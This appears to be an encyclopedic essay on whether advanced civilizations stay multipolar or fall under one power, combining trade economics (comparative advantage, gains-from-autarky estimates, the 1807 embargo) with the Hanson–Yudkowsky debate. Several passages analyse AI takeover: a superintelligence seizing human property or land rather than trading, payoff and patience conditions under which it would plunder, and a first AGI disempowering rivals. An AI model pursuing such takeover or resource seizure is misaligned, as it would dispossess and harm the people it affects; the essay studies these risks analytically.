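# Trade, imitation and the balance of power among advanced civilizations

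## What it means for a civilization to have one power or many

Humanity lives under nearly two hundred governments, and none of them can dictate to all the others. Whether a technologically advanced civilization would stay divided in this way or come under one power is a question of economics as much as of war and diplomacy, and progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has made it more pressing. The economist Robin Hanson argues that no single actor can outgrow a world economy in which everyone specializes and trades, and that a leader's technology leaks to its rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher Tom Davidson have described ways AI could let one project, country or alliance pull away from everyone else. Much of the disagreement depends on whether pulling away means being the richest, being able to give orders, or being impossible to catch.

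### The singleton

A civilization under one power is usually called a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain effectively, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton may leave these powers mostly unused.

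A singleton could be a world government, whether democratic or dictatorial. It could also be a superintelligent machine, provided that nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom imagines one that does little except guarantee security, so discreetly that the inhabitants hardly notice it. He also describes singletons that have no ruler. If every sufficiently advanced culture came to hold fundamentally the same values, those values together with their holders would form an "agency" in his broad sense. A moral code could have the same effect if it told its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people followed it and could check who else did, anyone still outside would have a selfish reason to join, and the code might spread to everyone.

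For Bostrom, these cases share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races that all sides would rather avoid. Pablo, in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the subject, says more briefly that humanity must behave roughly like a coherent agent. It is still hard to say when a society meets this requirement. Independent firms that trade under well-enforced contract law also follow a common code, but few people would call them one agent. Bostrom asks for a code prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour by the whole of society, and a bare rule against theft is far from enough to do that.

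A singleton can also contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. The fifty American states trade freely, compete for factories and tax their residents at different rates, all under a federal government that none of them could defy by force. So an observer who found lively trade among self-governing provinces could not rule out a single power above them on that evidence alone.

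People disagree about whether a singleton would be good. Bostrom grants that it could end arms races, but if it turned bad, so would the whole civilization, and no healthier neighbour would remain to overtake it or take in its emigrants. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people will converge on the correct moral view. They put more hope in bargains between groups that want different things. MacAskill's example, in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, is a deal in which environmentalists keep the Earth while utilitarians, who want to spread joy as widely as possible, settle distant galaxies. He lists intense concentration of power among the things that would block a future built on such deals. *Convergence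 and Compromise* explains that if only a few people hold power, the correct moral view is less likely to have a representative among them. But a singleton need not concentrate power, since a democratic world republic could spread it over billions of voters, and power can be concentrated without a singleton, as it would be under three rival dictators.

### Several powers, and the lead that could end them

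A world is *multipolar* when it has several powers, none of which can dictate to all the others. Scholars of international relations often reserve the word for three or more powers and call a world with two "bipolar", but in the debate over AI "multipolar" usually covers both. Forecasting such a world requires more knowledge than forecasting a singleton. *Superintelligence 17*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, notes that one needs to know how the agents interact as well as what each of them is like.

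An actor with a *decisive strategic advantage* could end a multipolar world. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson quotes Bostrom's definition of the term as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor with such an advantage could found a singleton but may not have done so yet, and may never choose to. Whether an actor has the advantage also depends on its opponents. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today.

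In the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), members of the reading group tested the definition against historical cases. One proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men twice defeated millions. Others replied that disease and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of the Spanish success. The same commenter suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. The United States never tried to dominate the world this way, and a decisive advantage is hard to recognize even in retrospect unless its holder uses it.

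### Output, coercion and staying ahead

Producing the largest share of world output does not by itself give an actor the ability to coerce others. In the comments under Katja Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the example of a team with a billion-dollar budget that becomes a thousand times more productive. Its output would then be worth about a trillion dollars, and it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to lose its assets to force than to start seizing the world's resources without serious repercussions. An actor might also coerce the world without out-producing it. Another commenter pointed out that a project would not need half of the world economy if it controlled a well-chosen small part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere.

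A country can be the richest, and even the strongest, for a century and then lose its place because others have learned what it knew. A RAND report on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do) opens with the question of when early leads become durable economic dominance and when they bring only temporary gains. In a case Davidson describes for Forethought, better technology lifts one country to 90% of world output, but it eventually reaches the limits of what technology can do and stops growing, and the others catch up. Its lead would last only if it had meanwhile secured something that nobody can copy, for which Davidson suggests the resources of the solar system.

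A state can have some of these forms of superiority without the others. A hegemon with 60% of world output that faced several nuclear-armed states could not tax them or redraw their borders, because each could respond by destroying its cities. It would therefore lack both of the powers in Bostrom's definition, and the world would be multipolar. The smaller states could threaten ruin but could not rule anybody, since domination takes more than the ability to destroy. Whether the hegemon had a decisive strategic advantage would depend on whether it could disarm them, which its share of output does not settle, though the share may matter later if it keeps rising.

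A world with two powers is still multipolar if they seal their border against trade. Suppose two governments each rule half of humanity, and no goods, people or ideas cross between them. Each government looks like a singleton from inside, but each could send missiles over the border, so neither can rule out a threat to its existence. Bostrom similarly holds that a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

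Bostrom allows that many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart for causal contact, meaning that nothing one of them did could ever affect another. Governments a thousand light years apart could not fight a quick war or trade in any ordinary way, but a fleet sent by one would eventually reach the other, so on a literal reading they are powers in a single multipolar order. Only regions that the expansion of space keeps apart for ever meet Bostrom's condition. A looser standard would ask whether either side could threaten the other within the period over which it plans, so the answer would depend on how patient the rulers were.

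### Arising and lasting

Whether one power will arise and whether a divided order will last are separate questions, and evidence can bear on one without settling the other. Bostrom's *singleton hypothesis* addresses the first. It holds that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, which Bostrom considers more likely true than not. His main evidence is that human political organization has grown in scale, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, with multinational organizations and regional alliances added since. If this trend continues, it ends in a single unit. He expects surveillance, communication technology and AI to make unification easier, and cryptography to make some centralized forms of it harder. Catastrophe may also encourage unification, as the two world wars did by leading to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

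Political units have tended to merge into larger ones, but this is weak evidence that they will eventually form a singleton. Large units have also broken up. The United Nations had 51 members at its founding and has 193 now, largely because the European empires and then the Soviet Union dissolved. Neither the League of Nations nor the United Nations ever had the powers of a singleton. Earlier mergers also often happened under pressure from an outside rival, and that pressure would fade as the last outsiders joined.

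The word "eventually" makes Bostrom's hypothesis much easier to satisfy. Suppose that a singleton has a 1% chance of forming in any decade. The chance that the world is still divided after a thousand years is 0.99 to the power of 100, about 37%, and after five thousand years it is below 1%. But if a singleton also had a 9% chance of collapsing in any decade, the civilization would be divided nine-tenths of the time over the long run. The hypothesis would almost certainly still be true, because a singleton would have formed at some point. How much time a civilization spends under one power therefore depends heavily on whether a singleton, once formed, can collapse.

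A singleton is stable if no challenger, from inside or outside, can displace it. Bostrom thinks one might remain stable forever if surveillance and mind-control technologies let it stop internal challenges before they emerge. A multipolar order is stable if any power that gets ahead loses its advantage before it can dominate, because the others copy it or combine against it, or because it blunders. Its members may still rise, fall, merge and fight terrible wars.

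In *The polarity problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the moment when one power might arise. The first AGI system needs time to prepare an attack that would permanently disempower its rivals. A second system starts later, by some lag, and needs time to prepare a defence. One power results if the attack takes less time than the lag and the defence combined. With a lag of 60 days, an attack that takes 6 and a defence that takes 3, the leader wins on day 6, long before the second system starts. With a lag of 15 days, an attack that takes 30 and a defence that takes 3, the second system is ready on day 18 and the world stays divided. In this simple form the model ends with the first attack or defence, so it gives little indication of how long a divided world would last.

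In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom allows that a world of several powers could later come under one, either because a second technological transition gives one of them a decisive strategic advantage or because they unite by treaty. Until then, incentives might keep power divided. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1, and finds that it, or something near it, would tempt most agents that maximize expected utility. In a complex multipolar world, however, even the strongest individuals cannot come close to absolute power, and pursuing it is very risky. A breakthrough that made it attainable would weaken that restraint. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) judges a stable distribution of power among many AI agents more probable than a singleton, because extra intelligence brings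 less than proportional returns, hardware meets physical limits and competitors stay close to one another.

### Two kinds of growth

Whether a lead widens by itself depends on how economies grow. Under *exponential* growth, an economy expands at a constant rate, so it doubles in a fixed length of time, roughly every 30 years in recent history. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay fixed. In Davidson's example for Forethought, an American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times as large.

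Under *superexponential* growth, the growth rate itself rises as the economy grows. Davidson thinks AGI could cause this because a country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would act as additional workers and produce more output to spend. He acknowledges that most economists expect no significant acceleration. If two economies of size 60 and 40 each grow at a rate proportional to their size, starting at 3% a year for the larger and 2% for the smaller, the larger has 69% of the total after 20 years and 86% after 30. By then it is growing by 30% a year and the smaller by 5%. The larger economy gains this share without force or special talent, because it started ahead and the two neither trade with nor learn from each other.

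## What gains from trade do and do not guarantee

Two economies that neither trade nor learn from each other can diverge steadily. Most economies trade, and each side ends up with more than it could have made alone. Some of the extra output comes from comparative advantage, which depends on differences between the partners, and some comes from specialization, which can raise output even when the partners start out identical. But mutual gains do not determine who gets most of the extra output, or guarantee that a stronger party will keep trading when it could take what it wants.

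### Comparative advantage and specialization

David Ricardo explained comparative advantage in 1817. A country has a comparative advantage in the goods it can make by giving up less of other goods than its partner would. So even a country that is worse than its partner at making everything can still have something worth selling.

Suppose an hour's work in a technologically leading country makes either 10 machines or 10 units of food, while an hour's work in a following country makes either 1 machine or 5 units of food. The leader is better at both. But to produce a unit of food, the leader must give up a whole machine, while the follower gives up only a fifth of one. Both therefore gain if they trade a unit of food for more than a fifth of a machine but less than a whole one. The leader gets food for less than it would give up to grow it at home, and the follower gets more machines by selling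 food than it could build in the same time.

Suppose a unit of food trades for half a machine, and the leader has 100 hours of work available and the follower has 200. Without trade, each divides its hours equally between the two goods. With trade, the leader makes only machines, the follower grows only food, and they exchange 250 machines for 500 units of food.

| | Leader alone | Leader trading | Follower alone | Follower trading |
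|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 500 | 750 | 100 | 250 |
| Food | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Both eat as much as before. The leader has 250 more machines and the follower 150 more, although nobody has worked longer or invented anything.

Adam Smith described the gains from specialization in 1776, using a pin factory as his example. Ten workers who each performed one or two steps together made about 48,000 pins a day, while Smith doubted that an untrained worker alone could make twenty. The workers did not need different talents to begin with. They developed different skills through practice, and they saved the time that a lone worker loses in switching tasks. Smith concluded that the size of the market limits how far people can divide their work, because a village does not buy enough pins to keep a full-time pin sharpener busy. Two identical countries can gain by joining their markets, since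 together they can support specialized jobs that neither could support alone.

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992), argued that the cost of coordinating specialists usually limits the division of labour before the size of the market does. This cost rises with the number of specialists. A large city has many paediatricians with much the same skills, who could divide their field further if the number of patients were the only limit. In their model, growing knowledge makes specialization more rewarding, so the division of labour deepens as an economy advances.

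How much a very large economy would lose by cutting itself off from trade depends on whether market size or coordination costs limit specialization. Suppose market size is the limit, and output per worker rises by 0.1% for every 1% added to the size of the market. An economy with half of the world market would then lose about 7% of its output by cutting itself off, and one with a twentieth would lose about 26%. If coordination costs are the limit instead, an economy already big enough to support every specialist it can coordinate would lose no output through reduced specialization. Robin Hanson's doubt that any single actor could afford self-sufficiency is therefore more persuasive if market size is the limit.

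### Who gets the gain

In the example, trade creates 400 extra machines, and the price of food determines how they are divided. If a unit of food trades for a fifth of a machine, the leader gets all 400, and if it trades for a whole machine, the follower does. At half a machine, the leader gets 250 and the follower gets 150. Comparative advantage sets the limits of the price, and demand and bargaining power determine where it falls between them.

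Relative size also matters, and it can favour the smaller side. If the follower has 10 hours of work instead of 200, it can grow at most 50 units of food. The leader must then still grow most of its own food, so a unit of food in its market still costs a whole machine, and competing buyers there would pay the follower nearly that much. The follower could keep 25 units and sell the other 25 for about 25 machines, instead of the 5 it could have built itself. It gets nearly all the gain from trade, so the leader would lose very little if the trade stopped. But if the leader's government bought food for the whole country, it could push the price down towards a fifth of a machine, because the follower has nowhere else to sell.

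Trade can also widen or narrow the gap between the two. Without trade, the original leader has five times as many machines as the follower. The ratio falls to three to one if a unit of food trades for half a machine, stays at five to one if it trades for a third, and rises to seven to one if it trades for a quarter. Both parties gain at each of these prices, but if machines help to build more machines, the leader's share of future output may depend on the price. The gains in Ricardo's theorem are relative to what each country would have had alone. A government worried about the balance of power is concerned with its position relative to its rival, so it may rationally refuse a bargain that would make both richer.

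The example also assumes that the follower has its 200 hours and land to farm, and the arithmetic does not show why the leader would let it keep them.

### How large the gains are

Economists usually measure a country's gains from trade as the share of real income it would lose by moving to autarky. They can rarely observe this directly, because hardly any country has given up trade altogether. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that in a large class of models two numbers are enough to calculate it:

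G = 1 − λ^(1/θ)

Here G is the gain, λ is the share of a country's spending that goes to home goods, and θ is the *trade elasticity*. The elasticity is the percentage by which imports fall relative to home goods when the cost of trading rises by 1%. A high elasticity means buyers can easily replace foreign goods.

To derive the formula, suppose the price of foreign goods rises by a small percentage x while home prices stay the same. The cost of living rises by (1 − λ)x, since imports make up 1 − λ of spending. Buyers also switch towards home goods, so spending on imports falls by θx relative to spending on home goods. This means λ rises by θ(1 − λ)x, which is θ times the rise in the cost of living. Each 1% rise in λ therefore corresponds to a 1/θ% loss of real income. Adding up these losses until λ reaches 1, where the country buys nothing from abroad, gives the formula.

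In 2000 the United States spent about 7% of its total expenditure on imports, so λ, the share spent on domestic goods, was 0.93. If the elasticity θ is 5, leaving trade would reduce its real income by 1.4%. Estimates of θ run from 5 to 10, and at 10 the loss is only 0.7%. A country that spent half its total on imports would lose about 13% with θ = 5.

Arkolakis and colleagues emphasize that the formula covers models in which countries trade because their productivity differs and models in which firms trade specialized varieties made under economies of scale. One calculation can therefore capture both kinds of gain. But the models also share strong assumptions. They all have a single factor of production, balanced trade, and profits that are a constant share of revenue. They also use a single elasticity to describe how buyers substitute between home and foreign goods, and the same elasticity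 applies whether the country gives up its first barrel of imported oil or its last.

*Trade Theory with Numbers* (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2013) applies the formula to 40 countries, using data for 2008 and θ = 5. The estimated gains are 1.5% for Brazil, 1.7% for Japan and 1.8% for the United States, compared with 7.6% for Slovakia, 8.0% for Ireland and 8.1% for Hungary. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare warn against taking these numbers too literally. They also report that models with several sectors and with trade in intermediate goods tend to give significantly larger gains.

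Intermediate goods are the parts and materials that firms buy to make other things. Losing foreign parts makes home products more expensive, including parts that go into other products, so the damage compounds. In Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum's standard one-sector version, the exponent 1/θ is divided by the share of production costs that firms pay to their own workers rather than to suppliers. If that share is a half, the exponent doubles.

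| Share of spending on home goods (λ) | Loss from autarky, θ = 5 | Loss when intermediate goods are half of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.93 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 0.75 | 5.6% | 10.9% |
| 0.50 | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| 0.25 | 24.2% | 42.6% |

Differences between sectors can matter even more. Suppose an economy spends 95% of its money in sectors where it makes nearly everything at home (λ = 0.98) and substitution is easy (θ = 5). It spends the other 5% on advanced computer chips, where it makes only a fifth of what it uses and substitution is hard (θ = 1). Overall it buys 94% of its goods at home, and the simple formula gives a loss of 1.2%. Calculating the loss sector by sector gives 8.1%, almost all of it from chips. A leader may therefore depend heavily on a few suppliers even when imports are a small share of its total spending.

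Two historical episodes provide a check on the models. Japan had been closed to nearly all foreign trade for more than 200 years when Western powers forced it to open in the 1850s. In *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, Bernhofen and Brown (2005) estimated how much extra income Japan would have needed in 1851–53 to afford what it could have consumed with trade. They valued Japan's later imports and exports at prices from before the opening. If Japan imported goods that had been expensive at home and exported goods that had been cheap, the difference between the two totals is the most it could have gained. They put this at no more than 8 to 9% of gross domestic product (GDP). An earlier study, which looked at the large price changes without this framework, had suggested a gain of as much as 65%.

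Bernhofen and Brown chose their trading years, from the late 1860s to the mid-1870s, because Japan had not yet begun to import foreign production technology on a large scale. Their estimate therefore measures the gains from comparative advantage alone and leaves out those from foreign technology, which probably mattered most to Japan in the long run. Fifty years after opening to trade, Japan was a great power with a modern navy, and a gain of 8 or 9% from exchanging silk and tea for cloth could not have made it one.

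The United States did the opposite in December 1807, when Congress banned its ships from sailing to foreign ports. President Jefferson wanted to protect American ships and sailors from seizure and to put pressure on Britain, then at war with France. *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (Irwin 2005) uses monthly prices to estimate the embargo's cost. The prices of the main American exports fell by 27%, and import prices rose by about a third. At these new prices, the loss of the previous year's trade came to $47 million. Some imports still arrived early in 1808, and Americans shifted part of their production and consumption to other goods, which reduced the net loss to about $33 million. That was 4.9% of gross national product, with a plausible range of 4.2 to 5.5%, in an economy that exported about 13% of what it produced. Irwin's 2001 working paper had put the cost at 8%, so estimates depend considerably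 on judgement even in a well-documented case.

The embargo cost more than the simple formula predicts, even though it did not stop all trade. Imports were about 12.5% of American output in 1807, which gives a loss of 2.6% with θ = 5. An elasticity of about 2.5 would give a loss of 5%. The elasticity may have been lower because 14 months is too short a time to build factories, and buyers cannot easily replace foreign cloth until those factories exist. A leader planning to leave world trade could prepare for years, and its loss would then be closer to the long-run figure.

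All these results indicate that small economies depend on trade more than large ones, because they buy a larger share of what they need from abroad. If trade cost nothing and countries differed only in size, the fraction of its income that each spent at home would equal its share of world output. With θ = 5, an economy with a tenth of world output would then lose 37% of its income by leaving trade, one with half would lose 13%, and one with nine-tenths would lose 2%. If an economy with nine-tenths of world output quarrelled with one that had the remaining tenth and they stopped trading, the smaller would lose about 18 times as large a fraction of its income as the larger. Distance and tariffs make all these losses smaller, as the American figure of 1.4% shows, but smaller economies still lose more.

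Fast growth makes such a loss easier to bear. An economy growing at 3% a year makes up a one-off loss of 5% in under two years, and one growing at 30% makes it up in about ten weeks. Autarky would therefore do a leader little harm if leaving trade preserved its faster growth. It would do much more harm if trade also brought the leader ideas it could not produce alone, a benefit the formula does not measure.

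### Trading and taking

Some writers on AI expect comparative advantage to protect people from much more capable machines. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that humans are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, so they can specialize and trade with them, and can also benefit from the technology and capital that AI creates. A reader asked whether anyone had answered the worry that comparative advantage might guarantee a person work without guaranteeing enough pay to eat.

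The worry is sound for people who own nothing but their labour, whose survival is the subject of *On comparative advantage and AGI*. Suppose a farmer can grow 5 units of food on a plot where an AI system could grow 50, and AI firms are ready to pay a rent of 40. A farmer who owns the plot can rent it out and live far better than before, but a tenant farmer can no longer afford the rent and so can't fall back on growing their own food. Under Ricardo's result, trade leaves a party no worse off than it would be on its own, which is little protection for someone who would have no land on their own.

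Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further and doubts that even owners would keep what they have. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he accepts the theorem and gives an example in which trading hot dogs for buns saves the more productive country 1 hour of work in 26 and the less productive one 5 in 50. But the calculation assumes that both countries' workers go on existing. Horses kept their comparative advantage after cars arrived and could still pull carts, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to 3 million by 1960.

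Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to sunlight. The Earth intercepts less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, and some optimists expect a superintelligence that has the rest of the solar system to leave us that much. He compares this to expecting Bernard Arnault, with a fortune of $170 billion, to hand over $77. Humans could keep the light through trade only if they could use it to produce more of what the superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could produce with it, and Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect that. A participant in the discussion of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that even if humans could do this, a superintelligence able to take whatever it wanted could probably force them to work.

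The theorem compares trading with being left alone. A contributor to *Comparative advantage and AI* notes that it assumes both sides have the option of being left alone, and that it does not rule out one side doing even better by killing the other and taking its property. Yudkowsky has used the example of an AI that gets 10 by trading with humans and 1,000 by taking over. Trading is better for the AI than the 0 it would get by leaving humans alone, but it would still gain far more by taking over.

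Europeans in North America traded with Native Americans, including on a large scale in the fur trade for two centuries, and both sides gained. Settlers still took the land once they wanted it for farming and were strong enough to hold it. Yudkowsky observes that Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land Native Americans lived on.

The payoffs of 10 for trade and 1,000 for takeover are only illustrative, and a takeover attempt might fail. With a 90% chance of success, an AI would prefer trade only if failure meant losing more than 8,900 on the same scale. With an even chance, a loss of more than 980 would be enough. Nuclear deterrence works the same way, and would work even between states that did not trade.

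An economist's model of the choice gives a more hopeful answer than Yudkowsky's. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for human welfare and needs zinc that humans own. If humans can punish theft and find it worthwhile to do so, the machine buys the zinc. If nobody can punish theft but several superintelligences control different territories, each takes only part of what people produce, because people who lose too much can move to a rival's territory. A single superintelligence that nobody can punish still has reason to tax people instead of taking everything they have, because ruined people would produce less zinc the next year.

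The same condition governs both of these cases. Let S be what the machine gets in a year of taking everything, T what it gets in each year of taking a moderate amount, and s what it gets each year after having once taken everything. If it values next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's, it holds back when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With S = 100, T = 30 and s = 5, for example, it holds back if δ is at least 0.74. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would easily be patient enough, since it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. Holding back still falls well short of trade, because in both cases the machine never pays for the zinc. He acknowledges that a slave-owner who feeds and educates slaves to make them more productive would have the same incentive as the single ruler.

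The model's optimism depends on s being small, meaning that the machine gets little from human resources after plundering the humans. Thompson defends this assumption by comparative advantage, arguing that the machine's time would be better spent on interstellar engineering than on making zinc. But a machine that could build cheap robots to work the mines would need little of its own time, and it might get more out of the mines than the humans had. If s were 50 in the example, the machine would get 100 in the first year and 50 in every later year by taking everything, against 30 a year by taxing. It would then do better by plundering, however patient it was. Thompson lists three conditions that must all hold for the worst outcome: humans cannot punish the machine, they cannot flee, and the machine is short-sighted. The third condition is unnecessary if human resources are worth more to the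 machine without the humans.

Thompson also considers a machine that has only one chance to take anything. Humans could then produce just enough to live on until it paid them in advance, since it cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined. The American embargo was a real attempt by a weaker party to gain something by withholding trade, but Britain did not change its policy. New England's members of the House of Representatives backed the embargo by 19 votes to 15 in December 1807, then voted 28 to 1 against keeping it 14 months later. Thompson's model treats humanity as a single player, but each real seller has a reason to keep trading while others hold out. Withholding trade can still work, though mostly against a party that badly needs it. Irwin notes that a later American ban on imports, in 1811, seems to have helped persuade Britain to lift some of its restrictions when it was already in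 a slump.

Other economists look to law for protection. Hanson has compared people in a future machine economy to retirees, who own a good deal and produce little. Younger workers could vote to take retirees' savings or rob them, but they mostly do neither, because the same courts and contracts protect what the workers own. AIs that traded and invested with one another would also need secure property, and might be reluctant to weaken it to seize the little that humans own. This argument does not rely on comparative advantage, so it would protect even an owner who could produce nothing useful, though it would not help the farmer who rents.

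An AI's stake in the legal order is a better reason to expect it to respect human property than comparative advantage is, but the argument depends on how closely human property is tied to everyone else's. Suppose that an AI gains 5,000 from the legal order and, as in Yudkowsky's payoffs, would gain 990 by seizing human property instead of trading. If the seizure made other AIs trust it less, it would still come out ahead after losing a tenth of the 5,000, but not after losing a quarter. Legal systems have often kept such losses small by protecting some people and excluding others. American courts enforced settlers' titles against other settlers for generations while Native Americans lost most of their land, and few settlers concluded that their own farms were in danger.

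Human property is harder to single out for seizure when it is mixed with machine property, for instance if people own shares in the firms that AIs run and AIs keep their savings in the same banks as people. Property is also safer if there are several powers and each fears it might be the next to lose what it owns. A single power that didn't need partners could rewrite the law as it pleased, and its promise to respect property would depend entirely on its goodwill.

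## Whether an advanced economy could do without trading partners

A power that needed no partners would have to make everything it uses, and no modern country comes close. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), Hanson argued that none is likely to for a long time. He thought his intended readers, who like him expected enormous technological change, habitually imagined future machines and settlements as far more independent than anything in the present economy. He republished parts of the essay in November 2008, during a long debate with Yudkowsky. In *Total Nano Domination*, written for the same debate, Yudkowsky described a factory that could make its own parts and energy supply, as well as more factories.

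### The case for lasting interdependence

Hanson notes that a tribe of a few dozen people once made nearly everything it used. Towns and later whole regions specialized, until ordinary goods contained parts from several continents. Hanson credits this division of labour with making the world rich, partly because specialists who work near one another are much better at improving their speciality. Progress in one place has also come to depend on progress elsewhere. Each generation of computer chips is harder to design than the last, and designers keep up because a richer world can spend more on the work. When regions were isolated from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

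Many forecasts leave out this dependence on trading partners. Hanson suspects this is because human minds evolved to suit life in small, self-sufficient tribes. European settlers in America could feed themselves with farming methods they already knew, but a space colony could import only a tiny fraction of the materials it used, and few technologies from Earth would work there. Colonies on the sea floor or in Antarctica would be easier to build than space colonies, but hardly anyone wants to live in one.

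Another of Hanson's examples is nanotechnology, the construction of things atom by atom. The engineer Eric Drexler imagined refrigerator-sized factories that could make any standard consumer good. Hanson points out that manufacturing took about 15% of GDP and its physical capital only about 5%. Atomic precision would directly reduce only the cost of that capital. To reduce manufacturing's other costs, the factory would have to turn any design into a working production line, with its own quality control and error recovery, and that required much better AI than anyone had in 1999.

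Hanson also discusses the "local singularity", in which one small group improves some technology so fast that it overtakes everyone else. This would require a technology whose progress depended only on advances the group could make by itself, and which was enough on its own to take over the world, but he knew of none.

The case against self-sufficiency depends on comparing isolated economies with connected ones, since explaining why people expect self-sufficiency does not show that they are wrong. Hanson says small isolated units are becoming more capable, but small connected units are too, and remain far ahead. He accepts that self-sufficiency is physically possible but asks whether anyone would find it worthwhile, noting that very few people drop out to live on a tropical island. But a government that fears a rival may accept making its country poorer for the sake of security, especially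 if its economy is large enough to lose little by closing its borders to trade.

A reader of Hanson's 2008 selections found a larger gap in the argument. A company such as Google can use what the rest of the world produces while keeping its own best tools private. Hanson's comparison explains why the company would keep buying from others, but not why it would share what it discovers. Other companies could catch up only by imitating it, or could hold it back by refusing to sell to it.

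One of the essay's forecasts has done badly. Hanson expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before any single program could pass for human in conversation. By the mid-2020s, single language models could do that, at least in short conversations, and software as a whole had not overtaken people first. Although these models are general in what they can do, their developers still depend on the rest of the world. They trained the models on text written by millions of people and ran them on chips that no country can make alone.

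### A factory that makes its own parts

Yudkowsky accepts that existing technology spreads progress among firms and countries. No firm or country turned an early lead in computing into control of the world. A firm with better software still buys chips from a company like Intel and electricity from a utility. If it keeps its software secret, neither supplier can use the software to make chips or electricity cheaper, so the firm can build on its improvements only in the work it does itself.

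Suppose a 1% improvement in a firm's tools would lead to a further 1.1% improvement if the firm did all the work that those tools speed up. If it does half of that work, the further improvement is 0.55%, the next is about 0.3%, and the total levels off at about 2.2%. If it does 95% of the work, each improvement is larger than the one before, and progress accelerates until something else limits it. Yudkowsky doubts that using computers to make better computers has ever been powerful enough to cause this acceleration, even for a firm that did everything itself.

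Yudkowsky thinks nanotechnology might let an economy do without trading partners. Atoms of a given kind are identical, so a molecular factory would be surrounded by perfect spare parts, and it could build its own solar cells. He says such a factory "swallows its own supply chain". A commenter objected that atoms bond only in certain ways, so having the atoms does not guarantee being able to build with them. Yudkowsky guesses that someone given a modern computer in 1950 could not have taken over the world with it, because they would have had no chip factories to make more. He thinks someone given a nanofactory and a library of designs might succeed.

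Yudkowsky is willing to believe that a self-replicating factory would arrive gradually. A machine might make 25% of itself, then 90%, and then everything except "one last expensive computer chip". If 25 countries were racing, by the time one had machines that could copy themselves from raw materials, others would have machines that could do so from refined materials. The countries would all still have their nuclear missiles. Even complete self-replication would not give a country new weapons until its engineers had designed and debugged them.

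Yudkowsky worries more about small leads in the world that follows. When a laboratory develops a battery that is 50% better, factories may need years to produce it, if they ever do. If countries could rebuild their weapons to a new design within minutes, an improvement of the same size could cause a military crisis. Automated research would make matters worse. He imagines emulations that run at 10,000 times human speed, so that 50 minutes give them almost a year of working time. A state that makes its emulations 50% faster 50 minutes before anyone else gains an extra half-year to find further improvements.

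A lead like this grows more when the state does more of its research itself. If nine-tenths of the progress it uses comes from abroad, making its own researchers 50% faster speeds up its total progress by only 5%. If it then stopped exchanging ideas with other countries, it would progress at 15% of its original rate. Its researchers would have to become ten times as fast as they were originally to make up for the lost foreign research. A country with slightly better laboratories couldn't achieve that, but one that had fast emulations when nobody else did could do so easily. Yudkowsky grants that if the competitors traded enough of their research, a local advantage would not grow much.

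### Whether automation makes production local

Hanson replied that automated production need not be local, since different groups could each automate one stage and ship parts to one another. Yudkowsky offered computers as a counterexample, though he admitted that they proved nothing about factories. Specialized chips can do many tasks faster than general-purpose processors, and sending data is extremely cheap, yet a typical computer does hard calculations itself instead of sending them to distant specialized machines.

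Hanson's *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* explains that general-purpose processors won out because mass production made them cheap and programming one was usually easier than building a special device. These savings outweighed the extra time and energy they used. The savings from general-purpose factories would also have to outweigh their inefficiency, and *Toward deep automation* gives a reason to doubt that they could. A line of 1,000 devices that each make a single motion can do the work of 1,000 general-purpose robots. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the line produces 1,000 times as much per dollar.

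In *Whither Manufacturing?*, a December 2008 post, Hanson noted that when a plant processes bulk materials, its output grows roughly with its volume and its cost with its surface area, so a plant with eight times the output costs only about four times as much. Small local plants, however, save on transport and can offer more variety. Hanson saw no general law in favour of local production, and he observed that computing was becoming less local, a trend that has since gone much further. The largest AI models run in distant data centres, on chips specialized for the arithmetic they need, so Yudkowsky's analogy now supports Hanson's position.

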